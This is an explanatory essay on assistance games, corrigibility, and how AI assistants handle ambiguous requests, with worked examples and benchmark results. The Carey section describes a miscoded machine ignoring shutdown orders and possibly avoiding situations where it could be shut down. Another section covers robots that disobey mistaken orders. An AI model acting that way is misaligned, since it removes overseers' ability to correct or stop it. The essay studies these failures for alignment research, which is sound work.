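In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this as a game for two players, a person and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

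- the possible states of the world, and the actions open to each player
- the probability of each new state, given the current state and what both players do
- a reward function containing an unknown quantity, θ, which stands for the person's aims and which only she can observe
- starting probabilities for the states and the values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count

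In an assistance game, the person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, θ. If she wants coffee, the robot learns this and fetches it for her, whereas a robot that copied her reward function might learn to seek coffee for itself.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.48 and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. From two staples, the robot would infer only that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each,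 worth 50, so she loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

Asking a person and staying uncertain corrects the robot's errors only if the robot interprets her signals as she intends. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the person's best action depends on the robot's current beliefs, while what the robot should conclude from an action depends on her whole strategy. The robot therefore still needs an assumption about how her behaviour relates to her aims, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't get this assumption from observation.

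The game also assumes that she knows θ, so it leaves out needs she is unaware of, such as those caused by an undiagnosed illness.

When a robot serves several people, some may gain by misleading it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, using a game in which people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of their rewards. A person who pretends to prefer a worse option has to take it, and the researchers examine how far this discourages lying.

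### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a travel assistant finds a cheap, non-refundable flight. There is a 70 per cent chance that the traveller wants it, which would make booking it worth +10, and a 30 per cent chance that she doesn't, which would make it worth −20. Not booking is worth 0. Booking at once is therefore worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If the assistant asks first and reads her answer correctly, it books only when she wants the flight. That is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, minus what is lost by asking, which includes her time and the risk that the fare goes up.

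If the assistant misreads a share e of her answers, it will miss some flights she wants and book some she doesn't. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e,

again less the cost. With a cost of 2, asking beats booking at once only if 5 − 13e is more than 1, so e must be below 4/13, or about 0.31. This calculation assumes that she has a settled answer, and not one that the question itself produced.

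The more confident the assistant is, the less it expects to gain by asking. If it puts the chance that she wants the flight at 95 per cent, it will value booking immediately at 8.5 and asking at no more than 7.5, so it will book. If the true chance is 70 per cent, booking is worth only 1, while asking would have been worth up to 5.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies similar reasoning to a machine that a person may want to switch off. Because the machine's estimate of her utility may be wrong, it has a reason to let her turn it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the same model covers any decision a machine could leave to a person.

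### How more evidence can make a machine confidently wrong

The main objection is that a machine can be uncertain only among the aims it considers. If a person's real aim isn't one of them, more evidence can make the machine more confident in a wrong aim.

Suppose a delivery app assumes that a customer cares mainly about either price or taste, and gives each an equal chance at first. In its model, someone who cares about price orders the cheap lentil soup 80 per cent of the time, and someone who cares about taste orders it 40 per cent of the time. The customer always orders the lentil soup because she won't eat animals. Each order doubles the odds that she cares about price, so after ten orders they are 1,024 to 1. When a cheaper chicken soup appears, the app orders it for her without asking.

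*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that estimates what a person wants from her orders, some of which are mistaken. If the robot's model of what she values is accurate, it can eventually do better than a robot that always obeys, because it can ignore her mistakes. But if the model leaves out features that matter to her, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient one.

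*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can have the same effect. In its example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have got a sign wrong, so the machine calculates +54 where the true value is −50. It then takes the risky action whatever she orders, even if she tells it to shut down, because it calculates that stopping would be worse. This happens 5 per cent of the time, and the average loss of 2.5 is more than the 2 that the machine could gain at best. Learning θ doesn't help, because the error is in the formula that turns θ into a reward.

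Programmers could instead make the machine obey every instruction to shut down. In Carey's example, the person can then gain 0.9 on average. However, a faulty machine may avoid situations where she can give that instruction.

### Longer lists of aims and checks for a poor fit

One response is to have the machine consider more possible aims. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, adding irrelevant features to the robot's model of what the person wanted did little harm. The robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, but it still learned the person's preferences.

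Suppose the delivery app's developers add a third possible aim, avoiding meat, and assume that someone with that aim orders the lentil soup 98 per cent of the time. If all three aims start out equally likely, ten soup orders make avoiding meat about 7.6 times as likely as saving money, which gives the app good reason not to order chicken. But the app can consider this aim only because its developers thought of it. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would make the calculations unmanageable.

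Another reply is to check whether the robot's model fits. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders while it tests whether some aim in its model would explain each one. A good model should nearly always include an aim that explains a single order. If the model often doesn't, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were missing.

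Carey objects that a safeguard against some kinds of error doesn't protect the machine from the others. The original delivery app would probably pass the check, because a concern for price explains every order of lentil soup. Its mistake does no harm until the restaurant offers a cheaper soup with meat in it.

The two papers also disagree about how much a machine should rely on its own judgement. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a machine should treat a shutdown command as evidence about what the person wants. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but think robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

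### Whether assistants ask when a request is unclear

Developers don't usually train language models by solving assistance games, but a model can still ask what a person means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the models were simply given the ambiguous questions to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

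Newer models also tend to guess, and telling them to ask creates a different problem. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who revealed a preference only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. The table shows results for ambiguous factual questions. A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

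| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Detailed rules on when and what to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39% |

The best policy depends on the task. When the user wanted a chart from a data table, the simple instruction to ask raised the share of clean conversations from 20 to 30 per cent, nearly as high as the detailed rules did. Dutta and colleagues developed those rules by reviewing 600 conversations from the same sets of tasks, so the rules might help less on other tasks.

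A personal assistant also has to work out which details it can find in someone's records. "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant, the time and the number of people. Past bookings can show which restaurant is the usual one, but only the user knows the rest. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 130 tasks of this kind on a simulated iPhone, with a history of 3,051 events from one invented user's life.

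The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92 per cent of the required actions but got everything right on only 48 per cent of tasks. No model asked for more than 44 per cent of the details that only the user could supply. Some models never treated a missing detail as something that had to be decided. For example, a model asked to book a round trip without dates might leave the app's default dates unchanged.

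Ning and colleagues then told two models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85 per cent of the details only the user could supply, up from 26 per cent, and its success rate rose from 39 to 54 per cent. But more than half of its requests were now unnecessary or repeated.

Giving a model more of the user's history helped it infer habits but could also make it ask too little. A model can learn from a year of restaurant bookings where someone likes to eat, but it would still have to ask how many friends she is bringing tomorrow. Qwen 3.8-27B obtained 34 per cent of the details it needed to ask for when it had no history, and 21 per cent when it had the full history.

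### When people can't answer yet

Asking people questions helps little when they don't know enough to answer. A first-time hiker may have no view on how deep the tread on her boots should be. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of feature: those a shopper can describe when asked, those she has to see examples of, and those someone has to explain to her.

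In one study, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. The researchers did not check whether different examples would have led to different preferences.

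The researchers then had five language models help simulated shoppers choose clothes, films and books. The shoppers could form some preferences only after seeing examples or hearing explanations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a full description of what the shopper wanted, it found the right item 94 per cent of the time. When it had to learn this through conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 28 per cent of the time. No model brought out more than 54 per cent of the shoppers' preferences on average, and none explained technical features. GPT-5.2 used one in five of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly.

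Each simulated shopper had a correct item, usually based on something a real person had bought or rated highly. The test therefore treats the shopper's preferences as fixed, even those she has yet to discover, so it can't show whether a model would steer a real shopper towards a preference she wouldn't otherwise have formed.

*UserBench* (2025) found that allowing more turns of conversation did not reliably improve models' performance, and that many models failed to use the extra turns to learn what the user wanted. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), results varied with the kind of user, such as one who was vague, contradicted herself or got facts wrong.

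### How quickly a system can adapt to one person

A system that remembers someone's earlier answers may need to ask fewer questions. *P-GenRM* (2026) predicts which of two chatbot answers a particular user will prefer. With one example of the user's past choices, it was right 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 64.6 per cent with two examples and 72.7 per cent with three, but a fourth brought no improvement. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) compared several methods on new users and found that accuracy kept rising with more examples.

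Systems can also learn from how people respond to their answers, without asking for ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained a small model over 1,500 exchanges, adding a new preference after each 500. The model learned the new preferences and kept the earlier ones, which was right because they were compatible. If a user changes her mind, the model has to drop the old preference.

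Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that one simple kind of network can stay wrong about a new person no matter how many of her choices it sees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks the better answer 88 per cent of the time when the utility gap is 2, and 98 per cent when it is 4. Doubling the gap moves her from 38 points above an even split to only 48. A network that estimates the gap by multiplying those points by a fixed number, chosen to be right for the first gap, would estimate the second at about 2.5 instead of 4.

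Sun and colleagues present this as a limit on what can be learned from choices alone. However, the log-odds of her choices would give the correct gap of 4, so the network is at fault in this example. Sun and colleagues found that predictions improved when the network also received people's response times, since a quick choice tends to indicate a strong preference. But with chatbot answers, a slow choice might only mean the answers were long.

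People also change as they use a system. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, and others used one that drew on their earlier conversations or on a survey they had filled in. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. A developer who studied only the personalised models could therefore mistake the effects of repeated use for those of personalisation.

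### Letting people correct the machine

Clarifying questions usually cover only what a system has already identified as uncertain. Participatory proposals would let people challenge the system's interpretation directly. A customer could tell the delivery app that she buys lentil soup because she won't eat animals, even if its model didn't include that reason. This would help only if the app could add the reason to its model, rather than just record that she likes lentils.

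*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) explored how people might want to do this. Twelve people who used language models for research kept diaries for two weeks, noting when a model's response didn't suit the situation. Each then attended one of four workshops, which lasted about three hours, to discuss which of their values were at risk and design ways to respond. Their ideas included sliders for adjusting a model's behaviour and maps for understanding it.

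Participants mostly described unexpected answers, failed tasks and awkward social behaviour, and rarely abstract ethical violations. Some saw choosing not to use the model as a way to protect their values. A system that learns only from its conversations with people would get no correction from someone who stopped using it.

The workshops collected ideas and did not test a working system, so they don't show whether such corrections would make a machine's judgements more accurate. The researchers also recruited participants through their own academic contacts, and other people may be less willing or able to explain which of their values a model has got wrong.

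Correcting a machine also takes time. When told to ask before starting, Claude Sonnet 5 sent the simulated user an average of 1.37 messages per task, even without diaries or workshops. Someone who gave it ten tasks a day would have to answer about 14 messages. People who are too busy to reply or don't notice a mistake would correct the machine less, so it might serve them worst.
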